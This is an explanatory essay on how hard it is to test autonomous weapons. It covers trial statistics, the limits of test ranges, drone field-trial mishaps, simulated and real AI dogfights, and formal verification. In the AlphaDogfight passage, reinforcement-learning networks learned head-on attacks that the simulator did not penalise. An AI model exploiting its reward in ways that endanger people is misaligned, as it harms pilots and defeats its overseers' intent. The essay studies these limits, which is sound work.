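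Nobody requires a fighting robot to fail as rarely as once in a billion flights. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while protection against the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set a limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, although other writers have credited them with proving that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. How much can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. For a robot allowed to fail once in 1,000 missions, the obstacle is the cost of some 3,000 trials, which may be affordable for a cheap drone but not for an expensive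 vehicle.

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, since they too move among people and rely on trained networks. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the clean-trial formula to miles of driving. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

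That is the easiest version of the question. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. A smaller difference in safety would take even more miles to detect.

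This matters for the proposal by Lin and colleagues that armies should deploy a robot once its mistakes are no worse than a soldier's. If soldiers attack the wrong target in 1% of engagements and the robot does so in 0.8%, the formula Kalra and Paddock used gives about 12,400 trials for the same 80% chance of showing that the robot is better. An army would also need to know the soldiers' error rate exactly, and armies don't have that figure.

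Driverless cars have since driven distances on the scale RAND described. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). RAND had assumed a fleet of 100 vehicles, while Waymo was running more than 3,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, Waymo's rate comes to about 180 crashes, enough to estimate that rate to within about 15% by RAND's method. Deaths are much rarer, and the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate their rate would take 44 years at Waymo's present pace.

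Waymo gathers its miles by selling rides, so its cars are tested under the conditions in which they are used. It doesn't have to pay for other drivers and pedestrians, who are already on the streets.

A fighting robot's normal use is attacking people, so in peacetime a crew has to stage each trial on a closed range, with dummy targets, soldiers playing the enemy and a safety team. A loitering munition with a live warhead also destroys itself in the trial.

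Some of a robot's work can be tested at length in peacetime. It can drive for years with its gun removed, or watch a public road while a computer records what it would have shot. Such records could cheaply reveal that it mistakes buses for tanks. But these tests don't measure how well it works when an enemy is jamming its radio or hiding from it.

### What the formula takes for granted

The figure of 2,995 trials holds only if the trials cover the conditions the robot will meet in use, in the same proportions. If testers run all 2,995 by day, but the robot flies a fifth of its missions at night and fails on one in 20 of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 100, ten times the bound the testers reported. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. In war, the enemy also influences the proportions, and a test range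 differs from a battlefield in ways that no choice of trials can fully correct.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a crew stages 30 different scenes and runs each 100 times, for 3,000 runs in total. A network that has stopped learning will respond in much the same way to nearly identical scenes, so the repeats add little information. In the worst case the 3,000 runs count as only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5% rather than 0.1%.

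Each trial must also be judged correctly. If the judges notice only half of the failures, 2,995 apparently clean trials support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Judges may also record a success when a robot hits the right target for the wrong reason, for instance because its network has learned to recognise the wooden frame that holds up every dummy tank. Cheap computers now allow huge numbers of simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that checks the results.

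### Updates and learning

The formula also assumes that all n trials involve the same system. Strictly, a software update makes a new system that has had no trials. If an army runs ten trials a day and installs a new version every three weeks, each version gets 210 trials. Even if none of them fails, the bound for that version is about 1.4%, or 1 in 70, however many trials earlier versions have passed.

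A small update doesn't make all earlier results worthless. If engineers change only the program that controls a robot's headlights, and can show that it has no connection to the gun, most of the old evidence still applies. But it is hard to show that a change has no effect elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure. After retraining a neural network, engineers have even less reason to assume that the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

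Refusing software updates would keep earlier test results valid, but it would also leave known faults in place. The U.S. Army was right to send corrected software to its Patriot batteries in 1991 without waiting for 3,000 trials. As a compromise, an army can repeat a fixed set of old tests after each update. This catches faults the army has seen before but may miss new ones.

A robot that keeps learning after deployment is harder to keep track of because it changes without anyone installing anything. If 1,000 robots learn separately, the army soon has 1,000 different systems, none of which it has tested. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in an imagined naval system that keeps its own picture of the ships in an area. The system carries both its earlier guesses and real observations from one watch to the next, and the officer taking over can't tell the guesses from the observations.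 Its behaviour changes while its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing its memory would solve this but would remove the ability the navy bought it for. Similarly, an army can keep a learning robot testable only by stopping it from adapting to the enemy.

### Eight assumptions about the thing under test

Richard and colleagues studied *agentic AI* in command and control, the work of directing military forces. Agentic AI systems pursue goals without step-by-step instructions, use software tools and often keep a memory of earlier work. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and argued that agentic AI weakens all eight. They mostly inferred this from how the systems and methods work rather than from experiments.

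The study leaves out narrow rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning, so it excludes many existing fighting robots. The last column of the table applies the eight assumptions to such robots and isn't one of the study's findings.

| Assumption | What testers rely on | Does it hold for a fighting robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | One test can stand for a whole class of cases | Doubtful where a neural network classifies targets |
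| Specifiable inputs | Testers know beforehand what inputs the system will receive | No, because the enemy and the robot's own route affect what its sensors pick up |
| Fixed connections | The system exchanges data with a known set of other systems | Yes if it works alone, doubtful if it takes targets from other drones |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Partly, since one early wrong turn changes every later scene |
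| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Yes if the software and surroundings stay the same, no if the robot learns |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same from test design to use | Yes if people set the targets and area, doubtful if the robot sets its own intermediate goals |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Doubtful, especially for robots that work in groups |
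| Supervision | A person understands the system and can stop it in time | Often not, since it may attack without a radio link |

A simple robot that works alone, with fixed software and a short list of targets, therefore avoids several of these problems. It can still encounter unfamiliar inputs, possibly when no one can intervene. An armed robot that plans its own missions and exchanges data with others has nearly all the problems of agentic AI.

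One of the paper's imagined cases shows how the first assumption can fail. An AI planner proposes moving a maintenance unit and a unit that is guarding the main attack force an hour before it advances. A tester who classes both proposals as "unit reassignments" might check only the first, which is harmless. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims about a stated role in stated conditions, but that the evidence should have an expiry date.

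### Getting by with fewer trials

A test statistician would call it wasteful to pick trials at random and count failures. In a *designed experiment*, testers vary many conditions at once according to a plan, so that every trial gives information about every condition. For 20 conditions with two settings each, a standard plan needs only 24 trials to estimate the separate effect of each condition. Each condition, such as darkness or jamming, is present in half of the trials, and the plan balances the other conditions between that half and the rest. Testers can reduce the number of trials further by measuring a quantity, such as the distance at which the robot recognises a tank, because a measurement gives more information than a pass or a failure.

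The 24-trial plan works only if each condition has the same effect whatever the other conditions are. If darkness and jamming are each harmless alone but disastrous together, testers may miss this or attribute the failures to a third condition. Larger plans can allow for some such interactions, but testers must still assume that the robot behaves in untested combinations much as it does in similar tested ones. That assumption is often reasonable for the range of a gun, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is not safe for software, which may fail on one particular combination of events and work perfectly on similar ones.

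A *covering array* is a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. For three conditions, four trials are enough instead of eight:

| Trial | Light | Weather | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | still |
| 2 | day | fog | moving |
| 3 | night | clear | moving |
| 4 | night | fog | still |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. For 20 two-setting conditions, eight well-chosen trials include all 760 possible pairs of settings, out of more than a million combinations. If some pair always makes the robot fail, at least one of the eight trials will reveal it. But the four trials above would miss a fault that needs night, fog and a moving target together, and could miss one that appears only occasionally. Testers can cover every group of three or four settings by running more trials, although Richard and colleagues note that such sets of trials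 become harder to build as conditions multiply and some combinations are impossible. A covering array also doesn't measure a failure rate. Even if testers had drawn the eight trials at random, eight clean results would leave an upper bound of 31% on that rate.

With *sequential testing*, the crew checks results as they come in and stops once the results are clear enough. Suppose an army wants to distinguish a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials from one that fails once in 100, with about a 5% risk of error either way. Under a standard rule, it rejects the robot if a second failure comes within the first 185 trials and accepts it after 326 trials without a failure. A robot that fails one time in ten will usually be rejected within a few weeks. The method shortens testing much less for a good robot, which still needs more than 300 trials to pass.

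The crew must also choose its stopping rule beforehand and keep to it. If it restarts the count after every failure without repairing anything, even a robot that fails once in 100 trials will eventually pass 299 in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. A truthful report of 299 clean trials would then be worthless as evidence of the robot's reliability.

*Prior evidence* can reduce the number of trials the most. An army may already have results from laboratory tests, simulations or an earlier model of the same robot. If statisticians judge these to be worth 2,000 clean trials, the robot needs only about 1,000 more to reach the bound of 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the earlier evidence concerns the same behaviour in the same conditions, and someone has to decide how far that is true. If the older model worked in deserts and the new one will work in towns, 2,000 may be far too high.

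A good record with other products is even weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and we know nothing else about it, we should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. A company that has built five reliable robots would have a 6 in 7 chance of making its sixth reliable. They also describe someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe before the test that the system will run that long.

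## Why can a test range not reproduce combat?

An army that ran 3,000 clean trials would still have evidence only about the conditions on its range. In 2016 Major General Robert McMurry, who led the US Air Force's research laboratory, was working out how to test drones meant to fight alongside piloted aircraft. "You can't get the environment you need to test it in the real world," he said in Defense One's *The Air Force Doesn't Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen*, and he expected to rely on much more simulation. He was right about some of what is missing from a range, but an army could get the rest with enough money or time.

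### Live weapons and live jamming

Range staff keep people out of any area that a weapon might hit. They can work out this area for an ordinary gun from the direction of the barrel and the range of the shell, but for a robot that chooses its own targets, they have to allow for a wrong choice. The Bolt-M, an attack drone made by the US company Anduril, has a listed range of more than 12 miles, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). If a drone with that range picked its own targets and could turn in any direction, it could threaten a circle of more than 450 square miles. A circle that size would cover a large part of even Fort Irwin, the US Army's training ground in the Mojave Desert, which Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026) describes as the size of Rhode Island.

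Staff can shrink the circle by fitting the drone with a device that cuts the engine on command or when the drone crosses a boundary. But the drone may not have this safeguard in combat.

Testers usually avoid endangering soldiers by splitting the trial in two. In one half, soldiers move in front of an unarmed robot while a computer records when it would have fired. In the other, the robot carries live ammunition and faces dummies instead of soldiers. Together the halves check most of the machine, but nobody in either half is trying to escape a weapon that can kill him. Soldiers under real fire may freeze, crawl through a ditch or drag a wounded friend behind a wall, and the testers can only guess how often they will do each.

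Jamming during a test is a danger to people far outside the range. A jammer drowns out a radio signal by transmitting a stronger one on the same frequency, and satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the earth. With nothing in the way, a one-watt jammer 100 kilometres from an aircraft delivers roughly 160 times as much power to its antenna as a GPS satellite does. Airliners navigate by these signals, so US forces running a test have to clear the jamming with the civil authorities beforehand and may have to limit its power or hours, while an enemy in combat faces neither restriction.

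Testers can jam a drone at any strength inside a shielded room, but it can't fly far there. They can also program the drone to switch off its own radio in mid-flight, which shows what it does without a link. But under real jamming, the link may come and go or deliver only half a message.

### Civilians and surrender

An army cannot release a fighting robot among civilians to find out whom it attacks. It can hire actors to walk around a mock village, but the testers decide how many carry shovels or ride motorcycles, and the measured error rate depends on those decisions.

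Surrender is harder still to stage. The law of war forbids attacking people who are surrendering or who are too badly wounded to fight. Suppose actors raise their hands to surrender to a robot 299 times, and it never fires. By the usual calculation, it probably fails in fewer than 1 in 100 surrenders of that kind. But suppose a third of the people who surrender in the war can't raise their hands because they are wounded or carrying someone. The trials included no such people, so the robot might attack all of them.

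Testing with more actors and more gestures would help, but the testers would still be inventing the surrenders, and nobody has much experience of how frightened people surrender to a machine. Some enemy soldiers may also fake a surrender once they learn which gesture stops the robot. That is illegal, but designers can't assume nobody will do it.

### Secret equipment and large forces

Testers usually cannot get an enemy's newest jammers and decoys, so they use substitutes. Intelligence agencies may know roughly how the originals work, and armies sometimes capture one, though the enemy may have replaced it by then. At Fort Irwin, a resident American regiment, the 11th Armored Cavalry, plays the enemy against visiting units. In July 2026 it played the Chinese army, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. The regiment used real jamming, but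 if its idea of Chinese jamming is wrong, the visiting units trained against jamming they would not face in a war with China.

Armies also keep some radio frequencies and settings unused in peacetime, even during tests, so that other armies' spies cannot study them. A robot may therefore go to war with settings it has hardly ever used outdoors.

Cost is a more obvious obstacle. The July 2026 exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, was the largest of its series, yet computers still had to simulate much of the battle. Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, describes a simulation team of more than 100 people that represented enemy forces and neighbouring American divisions, which the Army could in principle have sent to the desert. An officer on the team said simulation provided what the Army could not represent in the real world because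 of "cost, availability, or experiment design".

### Somersaults and a cardboard box

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and the conditions in which they use it. It can happen without an enemy. In Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*, Command Sergeant Major Shaun Curry of the US Army's 25th Infantry Division said that some drones tested elsewhere broke down soon after they reached Hawaii, where it was 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38 °C) and the air was full of salt. An earlier trial in Hawaii would have revealed the problem, and the weather, unlike an enemy, would not have changed in response.

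People change their behavior in response to a machine. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, of a system for detecting people. For six days, a group of US Marines walked around in front of the system so that engineers could train its algorithm to recognize people. On the seventh day, the engineers put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from far away and touch it undetected.

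All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they shuffled along. Another walked up disguised in branches from a fir tree.

The system had learned from examples of people walking, so it probably relied on features they shared, such as an upright outline with two moving legs. A somersaulting Marine doesn't look much like that, and a box hides the outline and legs of a Marine underneath it. Even a human sentry who had never seen a box cross a road would know that boxes don't move by themselves.

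This is one official's story, retold in a book without published data, and the system was a prototype with six days of training, so the story doesn't show that a mature system would fail so badly. The engineers could quite easily have added boxes and somersaults to the training data. But the next eight Marines would then have tried something else, and no one could have used the system's record against walkers and boxes to predict how it would do against them.

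The trial was useful because the Marines could do what they liked and wanted to win. Project Convergence gave its opposing force similar freedom. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that a British brigade commander, Karen Peek, found this more demanding than a scripted simulation. But a real enemy has the whole war to find a weakness, not just days on a range, and can take a captured robot apart. It may develop its best tactics only after fighting the robot, so testers cannot include them in advance.

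| Missing from the range | What money or time can provide | What no peacetime test can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Live fire near people | Armed trials with dummies, unarmed trials with soldiers | People who really fear the robot |
| Heavy jamming | Remote ranges, shielded rooms, official permission | Very little, if testers know the jammer |
| Civilians | Mock villages, actors, recordings of real streets | Civilians' behaviour around the robot in wartime |
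| Surrender | Actors with many different gestures | The ways in which people will really surrender to it |
| Enemy equipment | Captured examples, copies based on intelligence | Equipment that testers don't know about |
| Large forces | More troops for longer | Nothing in principle |
| Enemy tactics | Free-acting opponents who gain by beating the robot | Tactics that the enemy invents after meeting it |

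### Attack drones in Alaska, June 2025

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for useful commercial technology, held a four-day trial in late June 2025 on a bare dirt range outside Fort Wainwright, Alaska. The office wanted cheap, long-range attack drones. The trial, which a Defense News reporter attended, was meant to show whether the drones could find a target, keep track of it and hit it fairly accurately while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications.

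Four companies had contracts, but only the two American ones, AV and Dragoon, came to Alaska. The other two were Ukrainian and were flying their drones in the war at home. On the second day, AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and then crashed into a hill. Dragoon's flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Neither drone did well under jamming, although both were getting closer to their targets by the end.

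Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to tell what had gone wrong, because jamming and software bugs could interact in complicated ways. Jamming disrupts communications, but these drones were meant to operate without communications, so the fault may well have been in the software that was supposed to take over. Neither crash should be counted as a proven failure of autonomy. It is also unclear whether the companies' improvements over four days made their drones better at resisting jamming in general, or only at resisting those jammers on that range.

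### Drone boats off California, 2025

The US Navy had three accidents with drone boats in three months. In May, boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped working during an exercise off California. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) reports that they had rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. Personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration at once, according to a passage of the article reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

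This was a fault in the autonomy software or in how people had configured it. The fail-safe worked as designed by stopping the boat, but a stopped boat is a hazard among other ships. Testers running one boat on an empty sea range would probably have recorded the stop as a success.

On 23 June, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies was under tow in Channel Islands Harbor when its engine started. The boat capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water, unhurt. The Navy ended the test early and called in the Coast Guard and harbour patrol, DefenseScoop reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the accident to someone inadvertently sending the engine command. If so, the boat also lacked an obvious safeguard, because it accepted the command while under tow.

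In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat struck its side at speed, went over its deck and carried on. Reuters, which obtained the videos, identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both this collision and the June accident. The software failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy programs from outside suppliers.

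Problems in how two companies' programs interact appear only when the programs run together. But it isn't clear that the moving boat failed to recognise an obstacle, because BlackSea's boats can also run by remote control and neither report establishes whether this one was running autonomously. The Defense Innovation Unit suspended a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, after the collision. L3Harris said it stood behind the product.

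### Ten days in the Mojave, July 2026

Project Convergence Capstone 6 ran at Fort Irwin from 20 to 29 July 2026. About 10,000 participants tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The main one was a new command network, but soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division also took armed and unarmed drones into mock battles against the 11th Armored Cavalry.

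Much of the trouble came from hardware overheating. Ramontez Bennett, a sergeant who flew the Bolt-M, told DefenseScoop that it overheated if he kept it in the air for long while looking for targets. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures. Batteries also performed poorly. According to Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026), Starlink satellite terminals got so hot that they carried less data, and soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

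Communications caused most of the other problems. Desert ridges cut the radio links between drones and operators, and soldiers had to carry antennas uphill to restore the links, which could have revealed their position to the enemy. Jamming spoiled the video until the operators flew the drones higher. Hürriyet Daily News reports, however, that a Shadow drone kept its link while the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies.

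Human error is harder to measure. The organisers kept the manufacturers out of the training area because soldiers in a war would have to manage without them. This was more realistic, but it made failures harder to explain. One soldier reported a 30-second delay with the Rogue 1, a drone made by Teledyne FLIR. The company called the account "suspect" and said it had been given very little time to train the operators. Army evaluators compared soldiers' complaints with data logs, but they concentrated on the command network. People outside the companies may never learn whether the operator or the machine was at fault in some of the drone problems.

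The ten days of mock battle produced much less evidence about autonomy, and almost none about whom a fighting robot would attack if it chose for itself. The Bolt-M requires a person to approve each decision that involves AI, and soldiers said they identified the targets themselves from the video. Some drones could follow a target automatically or fly home after losing their link. Minval, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that soldiers flew for no more than half of the drones' maximum flying time, without full autonomy or help from AI. That fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) finding that most AI in the US military today consists of narrow applications that help people process data.

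### Which faults a range finds

Field tests are good at finding faults like overheating because such faults don't depend on anyone's ingenuity. If heat forces a drone down on three flights in ten, testers have a 97% chance of seeing it happen at least once in ten flights. They only have to fly somewhere hot, even if they don't suspect heat is a problem. Field tests are good at finding ridges that block radio signals and programs that stop exchanging data for the same reason. They are worth running even though they can't reproduce combat, because an army that skipped them would first discover these problems in combat.

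If a fault appears only when someone crawls up under a cardboard box, and nobody on the range tries it, 10,000 flights will reveal it no better than ten. Testers can improve their chances by paying people to beat the robot, and the DARPA trial suggests that this can be cheap and quick. Testers can rely on any weakness these people find, but finding none is evidence only that the robot withstands the tricks they tried and others much like them. It gives testers little idea of what an enemy will do after watching the robot fight for several months.

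## Can simulation, mathematical proof or built-in limits replace field trials?

An army that cannot run 3,000 field trials may run simulated ones instead. It may also ask mathematicians to prove that a robot's program will never do certain things, or build a robot that can do less, so that there is less to test. All of these methods help, but each depends on an assumption about the real world that someone still has to check in the field.

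### A million runs in a week

A simulator is a program that calculates what a robot's sensors would pick up and how the robot would move. Many times a second, it passes sensor readings to the robot's software, receives commands in return, and works out where everything will be a moment later. Testers vary the starting conditions between runs, for instance by choosing the weather, the terrain and the enemy's position at random.

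Suppose a mission lasts ten minutes and the simulator runs in real time. One computer can simulate 144 missions a day, so 1,000 computers can complete a million in about a week. A crew staging ten field trials a day would need 274 years to run as many. Simulations can also include heavy jamming, crowds of civilians and wounded soldiers without endangering anyone.

Simulation suits autonomous machines better than it suits most weapons. In the preface to *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, Brigadier General Henrik Sommer points out that the simulated robot and the real one may run the same algorithms. A simulation can then test the robot's actual decision-making, although its surroundings are still simulated. Sommer adds that an army could simulate a robot's next mission before sending it.

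### The simulated dogfights of 2020

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme, or ACE, in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in air combat. It started with the dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to get behind the other. In August 2020, programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner then won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

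The runner-up came from Lockheed Martin. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives points for good results and adjusts itself to earn more. The program set the controls 50 times per simulated second, so it could make 15,000 decisions in a fight lasting the full 300 seconds. The team ran 21 copies of the simulator at once on a large rented computer, and some of the networks needed up to a month of training. The networks practised against 30 different opponents and against themselves. The finished program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none.

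These results are impressive, but the simulator made the task much easier than real combat. It gave each program the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the noise of a real sensor. The program never had to find the enemy or tell it from a friendly aircraft, and it fired no shells. The simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone 500 to 3,000 feet in front of the attacking aircraft's nose.

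A program also learns whatever the simulator rewards. According to The Washington Times (2024), the AI that beat the human pilot had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The runner-up had three specialised networks for different moments of a fight. Two of them lost no points for getting too close to the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side, including head on. This made sense in the contest but could have killed both pilots in real flight.

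Pope and colleagues ran into another problem while their program was still in the simulator. Identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on two types of graphics processor, the chips that run neural networks. The outputs differed by only about a millionth, but the differences built up at 50 decisions a second, and the program lost some fights on one chip that it would have won on the other. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently, and dealt with the problem by cutting off the later decimal places during training. The problem arose even though the simulated world had not changed, and moving to a real aircraft also changes the wind, the sensors and the controls.

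### Flying the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how ACE teams prepared for flights in it. They first ran their software with a simulated aircraft, then connected the software to real flight hardware while a computer still simulated the surroundings, and then flew. DARPA had planned to test the software on smaller aircraft before the X-62A, but skipped that step and saved a year or more.

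The first flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. There were 12, shared between ACE and an Air Force programme on long-range air combat, according to the 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The real X-62A flew against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had no major problems. As it had expected, the team saw "some differences" from the simulated results, but Hefron did not describe them.

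In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to flying nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that by then ACE had made 21 test flights and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning.

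This was a sensible way to improve the software, but it measured reliability poorly because the aircraft kept changing. Even 21 flights without a failure, all with the same software, would have left an upper bound of 13% on the failure rate per flight.

Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch off the AI. Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights, which is encouraging but does not cover the other flights. The pilots also limited what the team could learn, because if the AI had begun a dangerous manoeuvre, they would have taken over before anyone could see whether it recovered by itself.

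Nobody has published who won the dogfights in the flight tests. DefenseScoop asked, but had received no answer when it published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it is unclear whether he meant real or simulated flights.

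The September flights tested whether software could safely fly a fighter close to another aircraft, but not whether it could decide which aircraft to attack. They also left out most of what makes combat unpredictable. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed what the X-62A still lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

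### Checking the simulator

Simulated results are only as accurate as the simulator, so engineers have to validate the simulator too. They record how a pilot moves the controls of the real aircraft and how the aircraft responds, then feed the same control movements into the simulator and compare the results. If the simulated aircraft turns too quickly, they correct the model.

Engineers built one detailed model of the X-62A from flight-test data. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes it as a combination of simpler models, each representing the aircraft in particular flight conditions. The simulator has to estimate how the aircraft behaves between those conditions, and engineers have no measurements for checking its estimates far outside them.

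A few flights can show that a simulator is wrong. Suppose it predicts that 95% of a drone's dives will end within five metres of the target. If five of ten real dives miss by more than that, either the simulator is wrong or the testers have had bad luck that would occur in only about one in 16,000 sets of ten dives. But ten dives that agree with the prediction provide very little evidence about a failure that happens once in 1,000 dives. To validate the simulator's estimate of such a rare failure directly, the testers would still need thousands of field trials.

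The simulated enemy is even harder to validate. Engineers can measure how a wing behaves, but they can't measure what enemy soldiers will do next year, and those soldiers may change their behavior after studying the robot. A simulator that only included people walking upright could have tested DARPA's person detector a billion times without producing a Marine hidden under a cardboard box. Testers can use a second program to search for ways to beat the robot, and it may find many that no person would think of. But it can only use moves that the simulator allows, so it won't find the box trick unless somebody has programmed boxes that people can hide under.

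Simulation is best for finding faults, comparing designs and choosing which field trials to run. A fault that appears in simulation is worth investigating on the real machine. A million simulated runs without a failure show that failures are rare in the simulated world, but only field trials can show whether the real sensors, controls and surroundings behave the same way.

### AI-flown F-16s in 2026

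The Air Force has since filled one gap in the X-62A trials. In April 2026, the aircraft used live data from an infrared sensor, which detects heat, to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* notes that the AI had previously responded to simulated data. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, counted 27 intercepts in eight flights. These tested whether the AI could reach an aircraft using a real sensor, but it may still be unable to tell an enemy bomber from an airliner.

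The Air Force is also modifying ordinary F-16s for AI control under a programme called VENOM. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes the usual progression from simulation and ground tests, which began in 2024, to flights in June 2026 that checked the modified aircraft. In July, AI took control in the air while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it. The pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

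In 2020, an AI beat a human pilot five times in a row in simulation. By September 2026, mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters had become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA's next aim is combat beyond visual range, and Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that the agency plans to move from single aircraft to groups. But Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing the work, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in war and how far anyone can trust it.

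In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, and the jet's software worked out the details. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the jet carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. No safety pilot can sit in this aircraft, so its safeguards have to work remotely or automatically.

### What a proof can cover

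*Formal verification* is proof that a program keeps a stated property for all inputs in a stated range. The proof covers the whole range at once instead of testing inputs one at a time. For example, if a hand-written rule fires only at objects faster than 300 metres per second, proof software can check every path through the program and confirm that it never fires at a slower object.

A neural network is also a formula, though a very long one, so the same approach works in principle. For example, a tiny network might take one number, *x*, between 0 and 1. One of its neurons outputs *x*, another outputs 1 − *x*, and the network adds them together. Suppose we want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can output at most 1, so a crude calculation gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the limit. But if we split the range in half, one neuron outputs at most 0.5 and the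 other at most 1 in each half, so the sum is at most 1.5 in both. This proves the limit for infinitely many values of *x* without testing any of them.

Larger networks may need an enormous number of splits. In a common design, each neuron either passes on a signal or stays at zero. Ten such neurons have up to 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of activity, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10^90. Provers avoid checking most patterns individually by ruling out many at once, but the work can still grow very quickly as networks get larger.

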